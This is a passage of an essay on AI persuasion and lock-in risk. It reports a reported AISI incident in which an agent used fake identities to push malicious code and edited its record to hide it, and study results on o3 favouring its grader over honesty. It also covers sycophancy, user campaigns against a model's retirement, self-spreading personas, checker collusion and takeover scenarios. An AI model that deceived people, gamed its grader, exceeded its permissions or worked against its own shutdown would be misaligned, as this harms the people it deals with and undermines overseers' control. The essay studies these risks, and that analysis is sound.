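The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and down, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days. The update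 combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Models can also learn from examples to persuade without being told to. Chang and colleagues ran Kowal and colleagues' test on a small open model, but removed the instruction to persuade. The model still argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories. After the researchers trained it on about 1,000 honest arguments for harmless claims, that figure rose to 59%. The rate for claims about weakening human control of AI also rose, from 25% to 33%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy had no reliable effect.

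So a company that trained a model to sell shoes might find that it also argues about politics. But the researchers had chosen the claims, and the model had apparently learned to take a side where it used to give a balanced answer. A model with an agenda would instead keep steering people towards the same few conclusions, whatever they wanted to discuss.

### Models that aim at the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer to showing a goal that nobody intended. The study examined whether versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training did what their developers wanted or whatever they believed their grader would reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training.

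The grader normally rewards what OpenAI's leaders want, so the researchers separated these goals by training two copies of the model on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks while the leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a coding task.

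| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version depended much more on what it inferred the grader wanted. These versions had no safety training, and the trend was weaker on some other tasks.

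This behaviour was learned, but it partly resembles a machine agenda, because nobody meant the model to prioritise the grader over its developers' wishes, and it changed its actions to suit its beliefs about what would earn a high score. The study didn't test whether it would try to influence people to get one. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. A model that sought only high scores might flatter or mislead its raters, and Højmark and colleagues warn that it could eventually try to seize control of the scoring. A model protecting another goal might behave well only until people could no longer change it.

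### The invented identities

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to put malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

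AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and concluded that the agent did so as a means of finishing its assigned task. This incident is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because the target was a real person who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident would be weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive people.

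AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one in five Mythos 5 runs, but the behaviour may start by itself less often than that, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

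An AI with an agenda would need this sort of cooperation between copies to run a long campaign. Here the agents cooperated because they had the same assigned task, and an agent has no reason to deceive anyone once its task is finished. But some tasks might take years. An agent told to make a company the largest in its industry could have much the same reasons to win allies and avoid being switched off as an agent with a goal of its own.

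### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to an AI model has already helped keep it running. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% said people depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Anger at losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent most users.

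The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). By then the protest had grown far beyond its first week. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Some people were making their own replacements, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some of what they liked may have survived in those models.

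*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This is a safety concern because a company might hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if millions of people loved it. This could happen even if the model had never tried to be loved, since training on users' ratings favours warmth. People can also become attached to things that have no goals, and have campaigned to save television programmes.

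It would be more plausible that GPT-4o had an agenda if it had often brought up its own retirement unprompted, or had been warmest to the users best able to help it. The studies of the campaign don't show either. At most, then, GPT-4o had learned to manipulate users, and some of the protesters simply wanted to keep a tool that worked for them. The campaign could still matter for later models, because accounts of it may end up in their training text. A model with a goal of surviving could learn from those accounts that loyal users can sometimes get a company to reverse a decision.

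### Personas that spread through their users

Some chatbot characters seem to recruit people to spread them. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts and found a recurring pattern. A user, typically of GPT-4o, would announce that their AI had "awakened". The character had a name and talked about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Soon the user would post its manifestos and campaign for AI rights. Many also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked.

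TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. The pattern was almost absent before January that year, surged in early April and faded noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Most of the users Lopez found were not psychotic, and some seemed unharmed, but she thought most of the characters reinforced false beliefs.

Lopez considered whether the chatbot characters might be deliberately manipulating people, perhaps as a clumsy first attempt at takeover. Some of what she found looks like planning. Characters wrote manifestos explicitly meant to influence the training of future models, and two of them conversed in a code that their users probably couldn't read. But she thought it most likely that a self-spreading pattern had emerged mostly by accident, through characters that were not themselves malicious. Gizmodo's simpler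 explanation is that the chatbots are probably copying cultish language from their training text.

Experiments in *Mind Viruses* (2026) on how ideas spread between AI agents give some support to these less sinister explanations. Agents passing on an idea also wrote about resonance, continuity and being carriers of memory, though these themes mostly had little to do with that idea. The prompts that started the spread also contained these themes, so the agents' use of them is not evidence that they had independently arrived at a common purpose.

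A reader of Lopez's essay objected that the word "parasite" ignores the users' own reasons. The reader argued that someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true. Lopez agreed that many users acted from altruism or curiosity, but thought the characters had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. She added that a mind-altering fungus would still be a parasite even if the ant it infected felt happy to spread it.

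We can't explain the spread without knowing what people believed, and in many cases a chatbot had encouraged those beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles that cast doubt on AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering a suppressed truth. This looks like an AI recruiting a protector, but a model that predicts text could write the same replies without wanting protection, because a thriller would continue the story that way.

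### Whether motives matter

People easily see intentions where there are none, so when they speak of an AI's "agenda" they may be projecting human motives onto trained behaviour. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines can also imitate one very well. When it plays a character that claims to want to survive, the claim is therefore poor evidence that any lasting goal guides the model's behaviour.

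The usual reply is that influence can be dangerous without a motive. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases, treats the pattern of ideas as what spreads and the character as only a symptom. A character could sincerely want to live in peace with people and still carry a pattern that harms them, because the versions of the pattern that get people to post most will spread furthest. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's habit of agreeing is enough, without any plan, to lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs.

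The parasite theory is at least testable. It predicts that by late 2026 the characters should have split into distinct types, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on public sites. If they all still looked alike by then, that would count against the theory. It also predicts that characters that get people to post a lot should do more harm than those that stay in private conversations. Public posts are a biased sample for testing these predictions, because researchers will seldom notice a character that never asks its user to post.

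The reply is convincing about harm, and it adequately supports the argument that beliefs could drift with nobody in charge. It gives much less support to the argument for an AI takeover, which requires the AI to adapt when people get in its way. A habit of flattery doesn't adapt when a developer trains it away. OpenAI largely undid its April update in about a day by restoring an earlier version. Selection among ideas can get around obstacles, but only after many failed attempts, while an AI with a goal could work out a new approach on the first try.

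Researchers could look for that kind of adaptation with a test based on Højmark and colleagues' method. They could give one copy of a model documents in which loyal users can prevent its retirement, and another copy documents in which users can't. If the first copy worked harder to win users' affection, across many subjects and without instructions, that would be real evidence of an agenda.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, models recognised that they were being tested and sided with the users or developers because they thought graders wanted that answer. So the lack of clear evidence that today's models pursue goals nobody gave them is reassuring only to the extent that they can't yet hide such goals, and it will become less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests.

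## Whether the harm could be permanent

False beliefs and bad values threaten humanity's long-run future only if people can't later correct them or can't undo what they did because of them. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that hurt a tenth of the world's population, but could not learn from an existential one. An AI-assisted dictatorship that oppressed half the world for forty years and then collapsed would be one of the worst events in history, but humanity could recover from it.

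If we judge the loss by expected value, as Greaves suggests, escape doesn't have to be impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of a world dictatorship that a revolution could overthrow but very probably wouldn't. For such a regime to last very long, its yearly chance of being overthrown would have to be very small. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium.

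### How a set of values could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could make institutions far more stable than that. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work people can. The philosopher MacAskill sets out their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

MacAskill's version starts with a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. Its leaders train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, then give it authority over the robots and AI systems that serve as army and police. They keep copies of the AGI in several places so no single accident can destroy it. As the working AGIs learn and change, the original can be reloaded to check that they still have the goals they started with. MacAskill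 compares this to American judges being able to summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

This arrangement would remove some common causes of political change. Rulers die and their heirs want different things, but a stored AI doesn't age. Soldiers and officials sometimes turn against a ruler, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies of it. AI surveillance, perhaps with reliable lie detection, could find dissenters before they organised.

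Foreign rivals are harder to remove. The leading power might conquer them or outgrow them, since a small lead could widen quickly if AI sped up AI development. Rivals could also sign a treaty enforced by AI, which might bind them even after both sides regretted it. A dictatorship could also last without ruling the world if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could overthrow another's regime.

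Copying an AI protects it better against accidents than against flaws it already has. If ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year is one in a hundred billion billion. But all ten copies would share any flaw in the original, such as a misreading of the constitution that mattered only in a situation its writers hadn't foreseen.

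Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-in* is more thorough, but nobody can yet test its central claim.

Leaders wouldn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If such a government had a 10% chance of falling in each of these doubling periods, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, or roughly 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling started at 10% and halved each period,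 the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

Persuasion matters most before this machinery exists. Most of the later steps need little of it:

| What the regime has to do | Main means | Role of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Win power and deploy the AI | Elections, coups or economic dominance | Often large, because voters, officers and engineers can still refuse |
| Preserve its values | Exact copies of an AI | None |
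| Enforce them | AI police and soldiers | None once they work |
| Find dissenters | Surveillance and lie detection | None |
| Keep out rivals | Military superiority, strong defences or a treaty | Some, if it relies on a treaty |
| Shape later generations | Schooling, or direct design of their preferences | Large with schooling, none with design |

### What ended earlier dictatorships

The totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century offer a partial test, because they controlled the schools, press and police and tried to remake what people believed. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that these governments killed over 100 million civilians but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He argues that the rest was mainly meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. If he is right, better persuasion could make such a regime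 less bloody and cheaper to run.

The main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. In chapter extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that military defeat ended Hitler's rule after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people live fairly normal lives again after Mao. In his account, war and leaders' deaths did more to end totalitarian rule than any mass loss of faith.

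Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky that they were. A regime that wants to last needs successors as committed as its founders. Contact with freer countries tends to weaken the successors' commitment, but if the regime raises them in isolation, it falls behind those countries. A world government would have no freer countries to fall behind. Caplan therefore thinks the great dangers are movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession. An AI that enforced a constitution would be such a technology.

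North Korea partly fits this account. It has passed power from father to son twice, kept its people isolated and become far poorer than South Korea. But it has survived, which suggests that falling behind is less dangerous for a regime whose rivals are afraid to attack it.

In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. The handful of past totalitarian regimes is too small a sample to support a precise figure, especially for a future with technology that none of them had.

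### How long indoctrination lasts

Nazi indoctrination changed many people's beliefs for life. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used survey data to show that Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews than other Germans did. They think schooling, rather than radio or cinema, was probably the most effective method. The increase was greatest among people from districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so the Nazis were partly strengthening an existing prejudice.

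Radio and cinema had weaker effects than schooling, which fits Mercier's view that mass propaganda rarely converts people. The effect of schooling is more worrying, because a child might use an AI tutor every day for ten years. However, *The Long Shadow of Nazi Indoctrination*, a commentary on the research, notes that anti-Semitism declined steadily among Germans who went to school after the war. The beliefs persisted in many of the people who had learned them, but much less in later generations.

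Communism also affected people's values after it ended. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) found that after reunification East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear. The difference remained 27 years after reunification and was shrinking more slowly than before, apparently because parents had passed on some of their views to children born after the regime fell. Wanting more redistribution isn't a mistake, and people may have learned it more from living under communism than from propaganda. But the case shows how slowly a society's values can change back even when nobody enforces them.

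In both cases, the change began after new governments had taken over the schools and newspapers. This suggests that beliefs can recover once control ends, but not that control has to end. A regime that kept control of the schools could indoctrinate each new generation.

Killing believers has sometimes had more permanent effects. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. A crusade between 1209 and 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

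### When people endorse the result

MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship probably wouldn't secretly hate it. If rulers could design AI citizens and choose the preferences of human children, they could create a population that sincerely supported them and never needed watching. People might also make their own values permanent. For example, someone might adopt a wish to obey a religious teacher and a wish never to lose that wish. Persuasion could have a similar but weaker effect without any new brain technology.

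The contentment of such people wouldn't prove that nothing had been lost. Suppose an upbringing makes 99% of children endorse whatever values their teachers choose. Their endorsement shows that the method works, but it isn't evidence that the values are good, because the children would have endorsed the opposite values just as readily. It would be better evidence if they had heard strong arguments against their values and could have changed their minds without punishment. A controlled upbringing doesn't show that the values are bad either, because it could instill good values just as easily.

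To call the change a loss, we need a standard other than what people now want. One candidate is what they would have concluded after fair reflection, with accurate information, plenty of time and nobody steering them. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly define what makes the future better or worse by the correct values or, if there are none, by the values that reflection would favour.

The obvious objection is that no neutral standard exists, because deciding what counts as fair reflection already involves values. A secular philosopher may want people to question every tradition, while a monk may think that only years of prayer and obedience let someone see clearly. It is also unclear whether to count a person's reflection from before the change or after it, since they might reflect just as carefully both times and reach different conclusions. MacAskill himself expects people's final values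 to depend on where they start and on their early choices about how to change. If so, the question of what they would have concluded may have several answers.

This makes some cases hard to judge, but not all. People who disagree about how to reflect could still agree that something has gone terribly wrong if a ruler tortures his enemies for entertainment. Anyone unsure of their own values has a reason to want society to stay able to change course, but someone certain of their values may disagree. As MacAskill points out, leaving a society's values open can seem reckless to people who fear that fascists will one day take over.

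If everyone is content and their values merely seem strange to us, the case that an existential catastrophe has happened is much weaker, even if people can no longer find out whether they are wrong.

### Which route could last longest

The harm is most likely to be permanent if an AI with its own goals gains decisive power. It could copy its goals exactly and wouldn't face a succession problem. Once it no longer needed people's help, its survival wouldn't depend on what they believed. This is a judgement about how long the harm would last, not how likely it is to happen. There is still no clear evidence of an AI system influencing people for a lasting goal that nobody gave it.

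A human ruler could achieve nearly the same permanence, but only with AI that reliably enforced what the ruler intended. Without such AI, the regime would face the problems that weakened earlier dictatorships. A ruler might also change their mind, though MacAskill thinks this is less likely for someone who never has to hear opposing arguments. A ruler who wrongly believed the AI was loyal might instead make an AI takeover permanent.

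If we consider persuasion alone, the case for permanent harm is weakest for drift, because nobody is protecting the result. The German evidence suggests that inherited beliefs can fade over a few generations when children grow up under different influences. Independent evidence can also slowly correct mistakes that people and AI reinforce in each other. But people might not notice that their values had drifted until they had lost the economic and political power to do anything about it.

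Competition could also make drift permanent. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes lock-in by an immortal ruling power from decentralised competition that makes the "fittest" values the most common. Competition needs no ruler to do this, because groups that adopted less competitive values would lose ground to the rest. However, the winning values might not be the ones that persuasive AI had spread.

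## Whether defences can keep up

Defences against AI influence need to keep people able to notice and undo their mistakes only until they have got through the irreversible decisions about AI. Most of the proposed defences work best against companies that sway people by accident, and worst against a ruler or executive who controls the AI and wants it to persuade people.

### Training models to be truthful

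Developers could train AI not to mislead people, but training it to persuade is easier, as Barnes explains in *Risks from AI persuasion*. To train a persuasive model, a developer only has to ask people whether an answer changed their minds. To train a model that explains things correctly, the developer needs experts to check the explanations.

Bengio and colleagues add that truthfulness training can reward deception that is harder to detect. If raters catch only crude lies, training will remove those and leave the subtle ones. Developers could instead train a model to promote its users' wellbeing, but they would have to choose between what users want in the moment and what those users would want after reflection. A lonely person may want to keep talking to a chatbot at two in the morning and wish the next day that it had told them to go to bed.

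Truthfulness alone would not have helped the woman near the reservoir. She needed an even-handed answer that mentioned the forty homes. In Barnes's most optimistic scenario, outside groups certify some AI systems as truthful, and those systems often report what different groups believe instead of taking a side. Such answers would suit a voter with time to think but would be less helpful to a minister who had to decide that night.

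This kind of training should help most against drift, since a company that sways its users by accident has little reason to resist fixing the problem. It gives less protection against an AI with a hidden goal, which might tell the truth only when it expected to be checked. It gives almost none against owners who want an AI that persuades people, because they can train the restraint away.

### AI systems that check one another

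One AI could check what another tells people. In a method called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. But the judge may favour the better persuader. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The checker also has to be independent. If both systems learned the same mistake, the checker will approve it. The two might also collude, even if their goals differ. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists collusion with overseeing models among the abilities the company is researching. And a checker can't expose a lie in a private conversation it never sees.

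Even a good checker may produce warnings that people learn to ignore. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 claims, one of which is a lie, and a checker catches 80% of lies but wrongly flags 1% of true claims. The checker will raise about ten false alarms, so only about 7% of its warnings will be correct on average. If it checked only the 20 claims relevant to irreversible decisions, and the lie was one of them, about 80% of its warnings would be correct. Checking fewer claims could therefore protect people better, provided someone could tell in advance which decisions were irreversible.

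Independent checkers are a promising defence against a single misaligned AI or a company that slants its own chatbot. They would do little if one ruler controlled all the systems, or if every system had absorbed the same drift in values from a shared culture.

### Labels and proof of a human author

Bengio and colleagues report that labels identifying AI-written messages have not proven effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are as likely as others to be deceived. These findings fit an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human expert.

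Readers can learn from such a label what wrote the message, but not whether it is true or who paid for it. The woman near the reservoir already knew she was talking to an AI. A notice that the water company had sponsored the reply might have helped her more, because it would have given her a reason to ask what the reply had left out.

OpenAI helps steer C2PA, a group that sets a standard for attaching a record of origin to a picture or video. Such a record could help a journalist show that a recording of a politician was real. A missing record proves little while many genuine files lack one.

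Proving that a person wrote something is harder, since anyone can paste AI text under their own name. A website could still require each account to belong to a real person, which would make it harder for one operator to pose as thousands of voters. Barnes thinks tools for telling people from AI might help, but doubts they would scale well. Such tools are mainly useful against outsiders who use fake accounts to seek power, and don't help with the influence of a trusted adviser that everyone knows is an AI.

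### Limits on companions

Companion chatbots already face some legal limits. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules about suicide. It also requires operators to remind children, at least every three hours, to take a break, and to have measures to keep sexual content away from them.

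These laws deal with urgent dangers to vulnerable people. They do not stop an AI companion from gradually changing an adult's politics, and the evidence on labels gives little reason to expect that reminders would. Barnes imagined stricter rules, including a ban on romantic chatbots for under-18s and medical approval for chatbots that act as therapists. Limits on daily use would address gradual change more directly, though Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict helpful educational and emotional uses.

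AI companions could also make it harder to pass laws regulating them. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagined companies winning public sympathy by having each companion tell its user that it was afraid of being shut down. The campaign to save GPT-4o suggests that some users would object even if no company encouraged them.

### Keeping some judgement independent of AI

In 2025, West Midlands Police in Britain supported a ban on visiting Israeli football fans with evidence that included a match that had never taken place. An AI tool had invented the match, and officials had not checked its work. Outsiders exposed the error, and the chief constable later left his job over the affair. This error was much easier to catch than a lie about a colleague's loyalty, because anyone could look up whether the teams had played.

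Institutions could protect themselves by having officials write down their own views before consulting an AI, or by having a few staff work only from original documents. They could also keep enough people in practice to run essential services without AI. General education about AI may not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that such education reduces manipulation.

The main obstacle is the pressure on politicians to keep up with rivals who trust their AI. A rule that applied to all politicians would remove this pressure, at least within one country, and would be less of a burden if it covered only decisions that are hard to reverse.

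Independent judgement could help against an AI's hidden agenda, a human power grab or unplanned drift, because people can check a claim without knowing who or what is influencing them. But it will become harder to sustain as AI improves. If an AI is right 99% of the time and the official checking it is right 80% of the time, most of the official's objections will be wrong, and her colleagues will be tempted to stop listening.

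### How the leading developers treat the risk

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, rated models' persuasive ability on a scale from low to critical, alongside their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. It said this was mainly because many of the problems need solutions across society and because persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria. It said it would rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research.

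To qualify under the criteria, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On this definition, a bloodless takeover that permanently ended self-government might not count as severe, though it could be an existential catastrophe. The last criterion is less restrictive, since it allows for slow harm that nobody can undo.

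OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks but calls the company's approach to it exploratory. It sets levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can catch a propaganda operation that uses ChatGPT, but not one that runs an open model on its own computers. OpenAI has also been rewriting its main framework because its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

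Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company tests its models for this ability in experiments with human participants, including those by Akbulut and colleagues (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). King says that a model's success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict its success on another, so a model that appeared safe in a test on investments could still be dangerous in politics.

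The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It introduced lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation. The company recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. That may be true of public propaganda, but the weak evidence for labels and education makes it a risky assumption. The framework also treats manipulation as human misuse of AI. It deals separately with AI systems that undermine human control, and the threshold doesn't cover drift.

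Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no threshold for persuasion. The company says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to deal with legal requirements elsewhere. Its separate compliance framework assesses harmful manipulation. The main policy does mention manipulation by a misaligned AI, which might influence how developers train its successors or distort the evidence about its own safety. This risk is close to the most plausible version of the trusted-adviser argument.

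The same policy recommends that, once AI can automate top-level research, developers should prevent even their own chief executives from using it to cause catastrophic harm. This would guard against misuse by a developer's own leaders, which a ban on customers' political campaigns does not. However, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

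### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

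An AI companion that tricked a lonely pensioner out of her savings could clearly fall under these bans. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly more trusting of AI would be much harder to prosecute, since no single conversation might cause significant harm. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not reach a government that built a persuasive AI for its security services.

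A voluntary code helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code's definition includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, whereas the examples in OpenAI's framework are all campaigns aimed at the public or democratic processes. A company could test its model thoroughly for election propaganda and still learn little about whether the model could mislead a minister.

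Because of the code, OpenAI and Anthropic both cover persuasion in the documents they wrote for regulators, although they leave it out of the lists of dangerous abilities in their own safety policies. But assessing a risk is only a first step, and there is still no agreement on how persuasive a model would have to be before a company should withhold it.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

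A defence against manipulation can itself become a way of controlling what people think. In one scenario in Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, technology companies respond to public pressure by having AI reply to false posts. They measure which replies change people's minds and use the results to make the replies more persuasive. The resulting system is built to persuade people of what experts and authorities believe, and they are sometimes wrong. Barnes points out that fact-checking on Facebook led to the removal of posts suggesting that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and she considers their removal a mistake.

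The problem can arise without bad intentions. Suppose a government wants to build the reservoir, and its regulator must decide whether an assistant's answer about the project is manipulative. The regulator may sincerely think that the forty homes are a minor detail and that an assistant that dwells on them is frightening people. If it therefore ruled the answer manipulative, opponents of the dam would find it harder to make their case, even though the regulator had followed the rules.

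But leaving AI companies alone would also give them power over thought, since they already decide how their models answer. Barnes warns of a point of no return, after which the people who control persuasive AI could take over any scheme for certifying truthful systems. She therefore wants people to adopt trustworthy filters before then, though an early filter could also preserve its designers' mistakes.

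Some defences need much less central judgement about what is true. A government could require companies to reveal who paid for an answer, or to let users move their history to a rival's assistant. It could also ban officials from secretly changing the instructions of an AI that advises others. Someone would still have to enforce these rules, but they would not have to decide whether the AI's advice was good.

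Several independent certifiers would also be safer than one, because an error or abuse by one of them would affect fewer people. But people could choose whichever certifier agreed with them, which would bring back the isolated factions that Barnes feared. This is probably the better risk to take when the danger could be permanent, since people in rival factions can still point out each other's mistakes.
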